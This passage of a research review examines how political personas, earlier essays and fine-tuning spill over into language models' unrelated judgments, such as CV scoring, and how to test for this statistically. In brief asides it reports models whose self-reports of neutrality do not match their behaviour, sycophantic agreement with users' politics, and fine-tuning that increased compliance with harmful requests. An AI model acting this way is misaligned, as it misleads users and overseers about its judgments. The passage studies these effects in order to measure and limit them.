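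A larger gap is that most of the outcomes belong in the openly political column of the table of sources and tasks, where a user's views are most likely to seem relevant. The models answered survey questions, discussed moral dilemmas and policy, or gave election information, and even the tool choices in the reading experiment were designed to have a political meaning. These results make spillover into politically sensitive work, such as summarising a report on a protest, fairly plausible, since the slant in the Princeton audit seemed to come from emphasis and a summary depends on emphasis too. They give much less reason to expect a user's politics to change the score of an accountant's CV. Researchers could test that directly with the Princeton design by having the same participants ask ChatGPT to score one fixed CV with memory on and off.

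## What happens inside the model

A one-sentence political instruction changes how a language model internally relates many concepts, including some with no party label, such as "soft" and "hard". Experiments with non-political personas show that a model can correctly report having no preference on an unrelated matter while the persona still shifts its choices. Most of this evidence comes from open models, whose internals researchers can access, and from personas that were still active when the models were tested. The evidence rules out some simple explanations of spillover, but several remain.

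### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where words with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions.

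A direction in this space can also stand for a concept. Subtract the activations for "bad" from those for "good", do the same for several similar pairs of words, and average the results. The average is a direction that runs from bad to good. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of arrow *a*. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the direction from "conservative" to "liberal" has a positive cosine with the direction from "bad" to "good", then "liberal" lies further toward "good" than "conservative" does inside the model.

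Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction of this kind for American party politics. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe (a simple formula that predicts a label from activations) to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The probe gave a random Republican tweet a more Republican score than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Asked directly for the author's party, the model was right for only 64% of the tweets, partly because many tweets contain no partisan content.

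Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model was writing. A push to the left made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, while a push to the right made it predict a nightmare for taxpayers. The model sometimes also invented quotations from real politicians on the matching side. Information about party is therefore present inside the model and can affect what it writes. But all 150 test prompts were about contested political issues, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same push would change how the model scores a CV.

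### What a one-sentence persona changes

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a political persona changes the relationships between directions. The full system prompt for each persona was either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the analysis on seven other open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

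Under each prompt, they recorded the activations for 9,493 common words. They also built 33 semantic axes, which are directions between opposites such as soft and hard, wise and foolish, or liberal and conservative. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of words:

*a* = (1/10) Σ [*h*(positive word) − *h*(negative word)]

where *h* is the activations for a word. Since the researchers rebuilt every axis under every prompt, they could see whether two concepts moved closer together or further apart.

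With no system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative had almost no relationship to its position between good and bad (*r* = 0.02). Words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" under the liberal persona (*r* = 0.75), while words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" under the conservative persona (*r* = 0.79). The helpful-assistant prompt produced only a weak relationship (*r* = 0.21), so an instruction alone doesn't explain the large changes.

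The axes themselves changed in the same way. The table shows the cosine similarity between the liberal end of the political axis and the positive end of five other axes.

| Other axis | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (v. them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Good (v. bad) | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Successful (v. unsuccessful) | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Strong (v. weak) | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Wise (v. foolish) | 0.39 | −0.37 |

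With no system prompt, all five values were between −0.03 and 0.10.

A model playing a liberal unsurprisingly associates liberals with good things, but changes in how it relates concepts that aren't explicitly political matter more for spillover. The cosine similarity between "hard" and "good" was 0.29 under the conservative persona and about zero under the liberal one. "Hard" was also closer to "strong" and "certain" under the conservative persona. The similarity between "collective" and "good" was 0.29 under the liberal persona and almost zero under the conservative one. If a model used these relationships when marking an essay, a conservative persona might favour a blunt, confident style, but nobody has tested this.

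To see whether the changes resemble real political language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens from each side. These models represent each word based on the words that appear near it. For each of the 528 pairs of the 33 axes, the researchers took the cosine between the two axes on the liberal side and subtracted the cosine on the conservative side. They did this for both the personas and the word models, then compared the two sets of differences. The average correlation across the eight language models was 0.64. The correlation between the language models themselves was higher, averaging 0.84.

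A one-sentence instruction therefore seems to produce relationships similar to those in partisan writing. However, the liberal–conservative axis changed by far the most, and the 32 of 528 pairs that include it could account for a good part of the match. A correlation without those pairs would be a better test of whether the persona reproduces partisan associations outside politics.

### Which judgments move together

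The researchers also checked whether these relationships affect what the model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it associated a word more with one end of an axis or the other, such as good or bad. Just before it answered, they pushed its activations along a different axis, such as soft–hard. If *x* is the activations and *â* the direction of the push, scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

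*x*′ = *x* ± 0.33 |*x*| *â*

Pushing the model towards "hard" might make it rate words as better under one persona and worse under the other. The researchers measured this side effect for 1,056 combinations of a pushed axis and a rated axis, averaging each over 1,000 words.

Where two concepts were closer under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, pushing on one also moved judgments about the other more under the liberal persona. The difference in closeness correlated with the difference in this side effect at 0.69, so the geometry helps to predict which judgments move together. Much of the geometry is common to both personas, though. The conservative persona's own axes predicted its side effects with a correlation of 0.74, and the liberal persona's axes predicted them with a correlation of 0.57.

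These pushes are much larger and cleaner than anything a user's message is likely to cause, and the persona stayed active throughout. They show how a stance could affect a judgment on another subject, but not how often that happens.

Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth and morality probes on a model without a persona. Under both personas, the probes mostly still worked on ordinary statements but gave politically slanted readings on controversial ones.

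### A persona that shifts unrelated choices

A persona can also affect choices that, according to its description, it should not affect. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with personas that differed in their preferences about risk or time, not in politics.

In one example, the model plays a user who likes or dislikes risk, and chooses between a bright orange phone case and a muted grey one with the same price, fit and grip. In a separate question, it chooses between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. A taste for risk should change the answer about sales but not the one about phone cases.

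The experiment had three conditions:

- Bare: the prompt describes the user's attitude to risk and doesn't mention colour.
- Directional: the prompt adds a colour preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes.
- Neutral: the prompt adds that the user has no consistent leaning on colour.

In the Bare condition, a shift in colour choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model has to guess the user's taste and may have learned that people who like risk also like bright colours. This justification doesn't apply in the Neutral condition. There, the model's probabilities should stay the same when the attitude to risk changes, though it need not choose each case half the time.

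Ren and colleagues tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 "worlds", which are constructed problems where the persona should not affect an unrelated choice. They counted a world as shifting if the total variation distance between the answer distributions under the two personas exceeded 0.15. With two options, this means that the probability of choosing each option changed by more than 15 percentage points.

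When the prompt stated a colour or sound preference, at most 3.6% of worlds shifted in any model. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted, depending on the model. On 160 separately written questions, the range was 51% to 81%. Where a model shifted in both the Bare and Neutral conditions, it nearly always shifted in the same direction, so stating neutrality had left the original association in place.

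In 515 of 800 tests on the separately written questions, a model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy but still shifted its choice by more than the threshold, so misunderstanding the neutral statement does not explain these shifts. A model's statement that it is ignoring a user's politics would be similarly weak evidence that it is. Rewording the neutral statement, limiting the persona's scope or adding a detailed life story did not reliably remove the shifts.

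In a more practical test, the models chose between two investment funds with randomly assigned brochure colours. Risk-loving personas chose the volatile fund 95 percentage points more often than risk-averse ones when it had the bright brochure, and 69.5 points more often when it had the muted one. The irrelevant brochure colour therefore changed the persona's apparent effect by 25.5 points on average, although two of the five models showed almost no change.

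These choices are unusually easy to influence because, as with the otherwise equal CVs in the hiring experiments, nothing else favours either option.

### Blocking attention to the persona

Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Researchers can set particular weights to zero, which stops information from passing directly from one part of the text to another.

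Ren and colleagues blocked two routes by which the persona might affect the colour choice. Blocking the route from the persona to the statement of neutrality didn't reliably reduce the shifts, and made them larger in four of the five models. Blocking the route from the persona to the options and the final question reduced the average shift by 72.1% to 87.8%. Most of the unwanted influence therefore entered when the model compared the options, after it had processed the persona.

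The same block also removed information the model needed. When the researchers blocked the most influential 20% of the attention units involved, the average shift on unrelated questions fell from 0.328 to 0.096, but the persona's intended effect on risk questions fell to about half its normal size. Blocking all the units left only 3% of the intended effect. No level of blocking both prevented the shift on unrelated questions and preserved the intended effect in all five models.

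A stated preference works differently. In another intervention, the researchers kept the attention weights from the neutral prompt but substituted the information a stated preference would have supplied, which cut the shifts by 87% to 99%. The model apparently still draws on the persona, but the preference favors one option much more strongly.

Kozlowski and colleagues found a compatible pattern with political personas. In Llama 3.1 8B, the liberal and conservative geometries differed about twice as much at the last token before the answer as they did on average across the user's message.

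### When the stance is over

A user may later say that a political stance no longer applies, for example by writing "that speech was only for a debate class". In the models considered here, later text can't change the activations already computed for earlier tokens. The model computes new activations for the user's sentence, and it can use both these and the speech's original activations in its next answer.

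*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied a grammatical version of this problem in 24 open models. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" rules that reading out. The abandoned reading still made the models more likely to use the same structure in a later sentence. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. In the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the activations for "the deer" removed almost all of this effect.

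Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrected. The old information continued to influence predictions in eight of nine models. In most of them, the influence came through the text after the statement rather than directly from the statement. A partisan essay could influence later judgments in the same way if the model's replies after it had picked up some of its slant. However, this evidence concerns grammar and corrected facts rather than politics, and an essay that the user has finished with isn't a false statement.

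Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, provide more encouraging evidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their measure of how well it did so at each point in a conversation was

margin = Σ [score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer]

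A negative margin means that the model's internal representation has flipped. After a conversation in which the assistant gradually claimed to be conscious, the margin became negative only for related questions, such as whether the assistant had subjective experiences. Questions about basic science were largely unaffected. The results differed little whether Gemma had written the assistant's replies or the researchers had inserted them from another source.

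When the conversation was an argument between two models, the representation swung back and forth as Gemma played each side. It changed much less after a science-fiction story that the user had requested. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adjusts to the role it is currently playing. If they are right, an op-ed clearly written on request should have a smaller lasting effect than a long conversation in which the assistant speaks as a partisan.

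Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models' activations moved furthest from their default assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it during coding and writing. Neither this paper nor the study by Lampinen and colleagues, which used only a few conversations, tested political essays. GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote a requested essay about him, but those ratings concerned the essay's subject, where Lampinen and colleagues would expect the largest change.

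### When training on one subject moves views on others

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Unlike a stance set in a conversation, it changes the model's parameters, but it can still show which opinions the model has learned to associate with each other.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One set of answers favoured free markets, another leaned left and a third was meant to be balanced. The answers were dry, factually defensible and confined to economics. Another model then judged the fine-tuned models' replies on other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

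Training GPT-4.1 on right-wing economics answers moved it 0.186 to the right on these other subjects, and training it on left-wing ones moved it 0.168 to the left, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one political subject can therefore move a model's views on others. The balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so the comparison between the left- and right-trained models is the more reliable one. Gemma 3 12B shifted less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

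The training even changed answers to questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right" options, which included clockwise and starboard, 47% of the time. The right-trained models chose them 54% to 55% of the time, and the left-trained models 39% to 42%. No political belief explains a preference for starboard, and the researchers suggest that this effect may be a shallow association between words.

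Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied why training a model to take a political stance on one subject shifts its views on others. They compared left-trained and right-trained versions of four small Llama and Qwen models on six subjects. Some neurons (individual units) differed between the versions on every subject, and others differed on only one. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the right-trained version into the original model moved its views to the right on all six subjects. Keeping those neurons fixed during training reduced the spread to other subjects by about 20% on average, so they are part of the cause, but most of the spread must have happened in some other way.

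### Forecasting side effects

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked whether anyone could predict such side effects. They studied 24 traits, including sycophancy, appetite for risk and punitiveness, but not party politics. They tried to increase each trait in four ways: with a system prompt, with eight examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing the trait. Then they measured how all the other traits changed. They used Nemotron 3 Super 120B and two versions of Qwen3.5 9B.

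A typical side effect of fine-tuning was about a quarter the size of the intended change. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked these side effects.

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
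| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

A system prompt for the trait did no better than the average effect of training on everything else. Much of the change evidently had little to do with the trait the researchers chose. In Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuning tended to undo some of the character its developer had trained into it, whatever the examples were about.

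Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, a side effect that would have been hard to guess. This is a reason to measure political spillover directly instead of inferring it from what seems related. The best forecasts of side effects also required training other models first, so they save little effort.

### Why training and prompting may differ

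Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning on economics examples with putting five of those examples in the prompt. The prompted examples reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions. On other subjects, they usually shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by less, and the right-wing examples had little effect on most subjects. Results were similar when the examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, which more closely resembles a political stance that ended earlier in the conversation.

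The gap may arise partly because a stance in a prompt stays visible as a separate piece of text, which the model can give less weight when the next question is about something else. Fine-tuning leaves no such text to discount, because it changes how the model processes everything. It may also be easier for the model to fit 200 right-wing answers by becoming more right-wing in general than by learning a rule that applies only to economics.

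A prompt also leaves the model's safety training intact, while fine-tuning can weaken it. Graham and colleagues found the largest gaps on extreme statements that safety training would normally suppress. The prompt contained five examples and fine-tuning made four passes through 200, so part of the gap may come from the amount of material rather than the method.

The fine-tuning results help identify where a stance might spread, but it would probably spread less far in an ordinary conversation.

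### Five explanations and their predictions

The table compares five explanations for why a model's later judgments might change after it writes a partisan essay. It lists what each explanation predicts in three cases: the user then says the essay is finished and irrelevant, the model only reads the essay as a stranger's work, or the model judges the same CV after a left-wing essay and after a right-wing one.

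| Explanation | Essay declared irrelevant | Essay by a stranger | Left v. right, same CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction still obeyed | Shift disappears | No shift | Differ only if the instruction covers the CV |
| Inferred character | Shift shrinks | Shift shrinks | Differ as the two kinds of partisan would |
| Learned associations | Most of the shift remains | Most of the shift remains | Differ if the CV mentions something linked to the essay |
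| Disturbance from format | Shift remains | Shift remains if the layout is similar | Same shift, also after a non-political essay |
| Pleasing the user | Shift remains unless the user disowns the view | Shift shrinks unless the user seems to agree | Little or no difference |

The simplest explanation for the results of most persona experiments is that the model was following an instruction that still applied. That explanation works less well when the stance had ended. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted even though researchers had told it not to rely on the essay. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a similar failure with a tool whose description contained loaded language. Telling Gemini and Grok to treat that language as cosmetic didn't remove its effect on their reports.

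A weak model may also keep following an instruction that the user has withdrawn. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, had models write code under extra requirements and then cancelled one. Qwen3 8B still followed the cancelled requirement in about 1% of cases when there were two extra requirements and 40% when there were eight, while two stronger models never or almost never did. So if a model's judgments stay shifted after the user withdraws an instruction to take a political stance, that is better evidence against obedience in a strong model than in a weak one.

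*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports a broader test, in which users had pressed models to accept wrong answers. Asking the model to start afresh restored its original behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. The influence evidently came from the text still in the context, but this result alone doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

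The idea of an inferred character fits the political geometry well, since a short instruction brought out a whole pattern of partisan associations. It also fits the representations that swung back when a model changed roles, and the larger shift in GPT-4o's ratings when it had supposedly chosen which essay to write. In one version of this idea, the persona selection model, training selects among characters that a model has learned from text. Hunter and colleagues call this version directionally correct but far from complete, partly because different ways of increasing the same trait had different side effects.

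Learned associations can affect a model's output without the model adopting a character. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect "semantic leakage" and measured it in 13 models. For example, a model told that someone likes yellow may say that the person drives a school bus. The model could be going too far in building a consistent picture of the person.

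In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether one person's stated preference affects what a model says about someone else. After reading that Henry likes koalas, a model had to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite food. All nine models, most of them small, tended to give answers closer in meaning to koalas than they did without the first sentence. In four of them, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

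The pattern held for gender stereotypes. Models more often guessed that a stranger was a woman if the stranger had merely walked past a cosmetics shop. Across all the stereotyped concepts, a passing mention had 73% as much effect as a description of the person taking part.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't depend on a profile of the person. But their prompts were two short sentences long, and a reader might reasonably expect adjacent sentences to be connected. An essay and a CV in separate turns have no such connection, so leakage between them could be much weaker.

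Format explains a shift that is the same after left-wing and right-wing text, and the ratings of neutral faces were nearly the same after both. A tendency to agree with the user best explains survey answers that follow the user's stated politics. Several explanations may be true at once, since a model presumably builds a partisan character from learned associations.

The explanations differ most clearly in how much small details of the later task should matter. If the model infers a character from a speech against immigration, it might mark every applicant more harshly, provided it associates the speaker with strictness. If the speech works through learned associations, it would mainly affect the mark for a CV that mentions a foreign university or a second language, and would barely change the mark for an otherwise identical CV without those details.

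## How to test for spillover and limit it

A team can test for political spillover by changing the earlier text and having a model judge the same items each time. Under the assumptions below, 610 CVs are enough to detect a rise in the shortlist rate from 30% to 33% if the model judges each CV both with and without the political text. The surest way to limit spillover is to keep the political text out of the model's context when it makes the judgment. Telling a model to ignore information has often failed in experiments on race, gender and users' interests. No published study appears to have compared these remedies on political spillover.

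### The comparisons

Suppose a team wants to know whether writing about immigration changes how a model screens job applicants. The team collects CVs with no political cues and writes one request, such as "Score this CV from 0 to 100 against the job description, then say whether to shortlist the applicant." It tests each CV after different essays, keeping the CV and the request word for word the same. It uses a new conversation for each judgment so that one applicant's result can't affect the next.

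Six versions cover the main comparisons: an essay for stricter immigration rules, an essay for looser ones, an equally alarming essay about burglaries, a calm essay about bridges, and two separate runs with no essay.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No essay v. no essay again | Noise floor |
| Bridges v. no essay | Having any earlier text |
| Burglaries v. bridges | Alarming tone |
| Either immigration essay v. burglaries | Political content beyond its tone |
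| Stricter rules v. looser rules | Direction of the stance |

The essays should be about the same length, and the burglary essays should be as alarming as the political ones. The team also needs many essays of each type.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) shows why the calm essay is necessary. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a clean conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The usual verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. A history with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts shifted the answers by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 11 points for a history that was 90% "no" and 5 points for one that was 90% "yes". A researcher who compared only the mostly-"no" history with a clean conversation would have blamed the "no" verdicts for an effect that a balanced history also produces.

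The direction of these shifts is less clear than their size. Temkit describes the overall shift as towards "no", but by its own definition of the score, all three histories made "yes" more common. In a follow-up on two of the models, the probability of "yes" also rose after every history tested.

### Ended stances, distance and wording

The team should vary whether the request to take a stance still applies when the model scores the CV. In one version, the user asks for a single essay and then moves on to the CV. In another, the user adds that the essay was for a debate class and has nothing to do with hiring. In a third, the model has a standing instruction to answer as a supporter of the policy. If only the standing instruction shifts the scores, the model is probably just following that instruction.

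Tests should also vary the number of unrelated turns between the essay and the CV, for example none, 5 and 20. Existing results suggest that distance may matter less than expected. In Temkit's experiment, five slanted turns had about the same effect whether they came at the start or end of a 50-turn history or were spread through it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced single earlier replies in long conversations and found that the effect had almost no relationship to the reply's distance from the final request. But in both studies, the earlier turns belonged to the same kind of task as the last one. The effect of a political essay might fade faster once the conversation turns to something else.

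The length of the political text is also worth varying. Five turns shifted verdicts about as much as fifty in Temkit's main experiment, but Geng and colleagues found that models generally changed more answers as they read more of a conservative text, up to about 80,000 tokens.

Varying the wording adds more judgments than varying any other factor. Four types of essay, three versions of the ending and three distances make 36 combinations. Testing each with ten wordings on 610 CVs would take 219,600 judgments. Giving each CV one randomly chosen wording and using it in all 36 combinations would take 21,960, and would still compare each CV with itself. Debevc and colleagues similarly sampled their prompt configurations to limit the size of their experiment.

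A result from one setting may not hold in another. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that measured biases can shift with the surrounding text even when that text should make no difference, and suggests that many contexts need separate tests.

The choice of CVs also affects the result. In Temkit's experiment, the standardised effect was more than twice as large on items where the model had been undecided as on items where it always gave the same answer. Borderline CVs therefore make a test more sensitive, but a sample of only these will exaggerate the effect on ordinary applicants. The model's judgments of CVs that looked borderline in one run will also often change by chance in the next, so the second unframed run should use exactly the same CVs.

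### Sample size for a three-point shift

Suppose the model shortlists 30% of applicants without the essay and 33% after it. The rise of 3 points could come from 5% of applicants whom the model newly accepts and 2% whom it newly rejects:

| | Shortlisted after the essay | Rejected after the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted without it | 28% | 2% |
| Rejected without it | 5% | 65% |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the CVs whose decision changed. If the essay had no systematic effect, about as many decisions would change in one direction as in the other. With *b* new acceptances and *c* new rejections, the test statistic is

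χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

To plan the test, let *s* be the share of CVs whose decision changes (0.07) and δ the net change (0.03). For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the formula in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, which credits it to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor, becomes

*n* = [1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − δ²)]² / δ²

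This gives about 610 CVs, each judged twice. If the team instead used different CVs with and without the essay, the usual formula for two independent groups would apply:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / δ²

Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.33 and *p̄* is their average. This gives about 3,760 CVs in each group, so the independent design needs 7,520 judgments, while the paired one needs 1,220. The paired design needs fewer because it compares each applicant with themselves, which removes the variation between applicants, and that variation is much larger than the effect.

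With 610 CVs, the team would expect about 31 new acceptances and 12 new rejections, which gives a χ² of 8.4. Another sample might, by chance, produce 27 and 15, which gives a χ² of 3.4 and isn't significant. With an 80% chance of detection, the test would miss a true effect of this size one time in five.

Statisticians disagree about which version of McNemar's test to use. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, prefer an exact version based on the binomial distribution. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact version detects real effects considerably less often than the simple formula above or a compromise called the mid-*p* test. The simple formula and the mid-*p* test both fit the plan for 610 CVs better than the exact version.

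The number of CVs needed depends heavily on the assumed percentages. If the model's ordinary inconsistency added another 2% of changes in each direction, the net rise would still be 3 points, but the team would need about 960 CVs. The two unframed runs measure this inconsistency, so it makes sense to do them first. But a small pilot can mislead. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, a study of diagnoses by four models, set a minimum of 156 cases on the assumption that two of the models differed by 18 points. In its 30-case pilot, the first of those models was right and the second wrong in 7 cases, and the reverse was true in 4, a difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference of that size at the study's stricter significance level would take about 440 cases by the same formula.

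### Repeated runs

A team can also reduce noise by judging each CV several times under each condition. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. For *n* CVs with *k* runs each, the variance of the average difference between two conditions is

variance = (σ²_CV + σ²_run / *k*) / *n*

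where σ²_CV is the variance in the true effect between CVs and σ²_run is the variance between runs. In the paired comparisons Wang examined, which were between different models, the noise from varying answers was typically the larger of the two. If that also holds here, with σ²_run at 0.06 and σ²_CV at 0.02, five runs per CV would cut the variance by 60%.

Running the same CVs more times is not a substitute for testing more CVs. Temkit had 8,387 measurements but only 63 test items, and it estimated that those measurements were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The analysis should therefore average the runs for each CV and treat each CV as one data point.

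### Why accuracy can miss a shift

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 applicants are qualified, including 20 of the 50 who are newly accepted and 5 of the 20 who are newly rejected. Then 35 of the 70 changed decisions are corrections, because they accept 20 qualified applicants and reject 15 unqualified ones. The other 35 are new mistakes.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Without the essay | After the essay |
|---|---|---|
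| Shortlisted | 300 | 330 |
| Qualified but rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 60 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 880 |

Accuracy is 88% both times. The model is simply more lenient after the essay, which helps some qualified applicants and lets through more unqualified ones. Signal detection theory, which Düvel and Kopiez explain, separates leniency from the ability to tell good candidates from bad ones. With *H* for the share of qualified applicants whom the model shortlists and *F* for the share of unqualified ones, the two measures are

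*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In the example, *d*′ barely moves, from 2.21 to 2.28, while *c* falls from 0.26 to 0.10, meaning that the model has lowered its bar.

The same problem limits some reassuring evidence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text barely changed the performance of most models that judge whether content is safe. But it measured performance with F1, which can stay the same while a model flags more items, so some judges could still have become stricter or more lenient.

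Real CVs rarely come with a correct answer, so the team also needs constructed pairs like those of Castleman and colleagues. When one candidate was stronger, they counted choosing the weaker candidate and declining to choose as separate kinds of mistake. A political essay that made a model more cautious would mainly increase how often it declined to choose.

The team should record the score as well as the decision, since a score can change without crossing the cutoff. The team can also use the scores to calculate how many decisions would change at cutoffs of 60, 70 or 80.

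### Many comparisons, and a check that the test works

A study with 12 models and three comparisons for each has 36 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It is strict and requires a larger sample. With ten comparisons, the example needs about 1,030 CVs instead of 610.

A milder method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among a study's significant results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5% divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. For example, with five *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. Bonferroni's limit of 0.01 would accept only the first. Benjamini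 and Hochberg's method suits a broad search for affected tasks, while Bonferroni's is better for a claim about a particular product. With either method, the team should name its main comparison before it collects data.

When a test finds no shift, readers need to know whether it could have detected one. Kumar checked this by adding shifts of known size to data that had none and running the whole analysis 200 times for each size. With about 360 items, the analysis detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in only 19%. Kumar also warns that shifts detected by a test of limited sensitivity probably look larger than they are, because only samples in which chance exaggerates the shift pass the test. A hiring team could run the same check by changing 3% of the decisions in its second unframed run from "reject" to "shortlist" and counting how often the analysis detects the change.

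### Why a political questionnaire is a poor substitute

A hiring team needs to test the CV scores themselves, even though giving the model a political questionnaire before and after the essay would be easier. The questionnaire measures the model's stated opinions, which can stay the same even when its CV scores change, and vice versa. Debevc and colleagues found no simple link between a persona's place on the political compass and its effect on later tasks. For example, left-wing and right-wing personas lowered accuracy on their sentiment task by similar amounts.

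The scores are also noisy. Under the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, a model that answers every question at random would get economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, on an axis from −10 to 10. Two such runs would typically differ by 2 or 3 points with no change in politics. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering also shifted the scores systematically. A questionnaire is still useful for checking that a persona has taken effect before a test begins.

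### Replaying real conversations

A company with a deployed assistant can look for spillover in its own logs. It reruns the final request from a logged conversation without the earlier turns and compares the answers. It must also rerun the full conversation at least once, using the same model version, system prompt and stored memory. Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs will look like an effect of the earlier turns.

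Li and colleagues show how much this control matters. They replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replacing the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Among 1,924 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 303 failures became successes and 195 successes became failures. Some of those changes would have happened in a plain rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with random sampling turned off. They therefore compared edited and unedited replays of 40 conversations with Qwen3 14B. Editing a single reply still raised the average score by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, so earlier replies do affect the outcome.

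The main difficulty with replay is that the final request may depend on earlier messages. "Score this one using the same criteria" makes no sense by itself. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that in 45% to 50% of conversations, the user had stated some detail of the request earlier, such as a budget or a correction, and hadn't repeated it in the last message. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) classed 36.4% of users' messages in real conversations as self-contained. For most other messages, replaying the message alone would remove necessary information along with any political influence.

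In a second paper, *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier turns. GPT-5.5 judged that the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. When a summary replaced the earlier turns, the answer differed that much from the full-conversation answer in 30.8% of cases, though the two met users' requests about equally well on average. Each version was answered only once, so we don't know how often two answers to the same full conversation would have differed, and much of the 30.8% could be ordinary variation.

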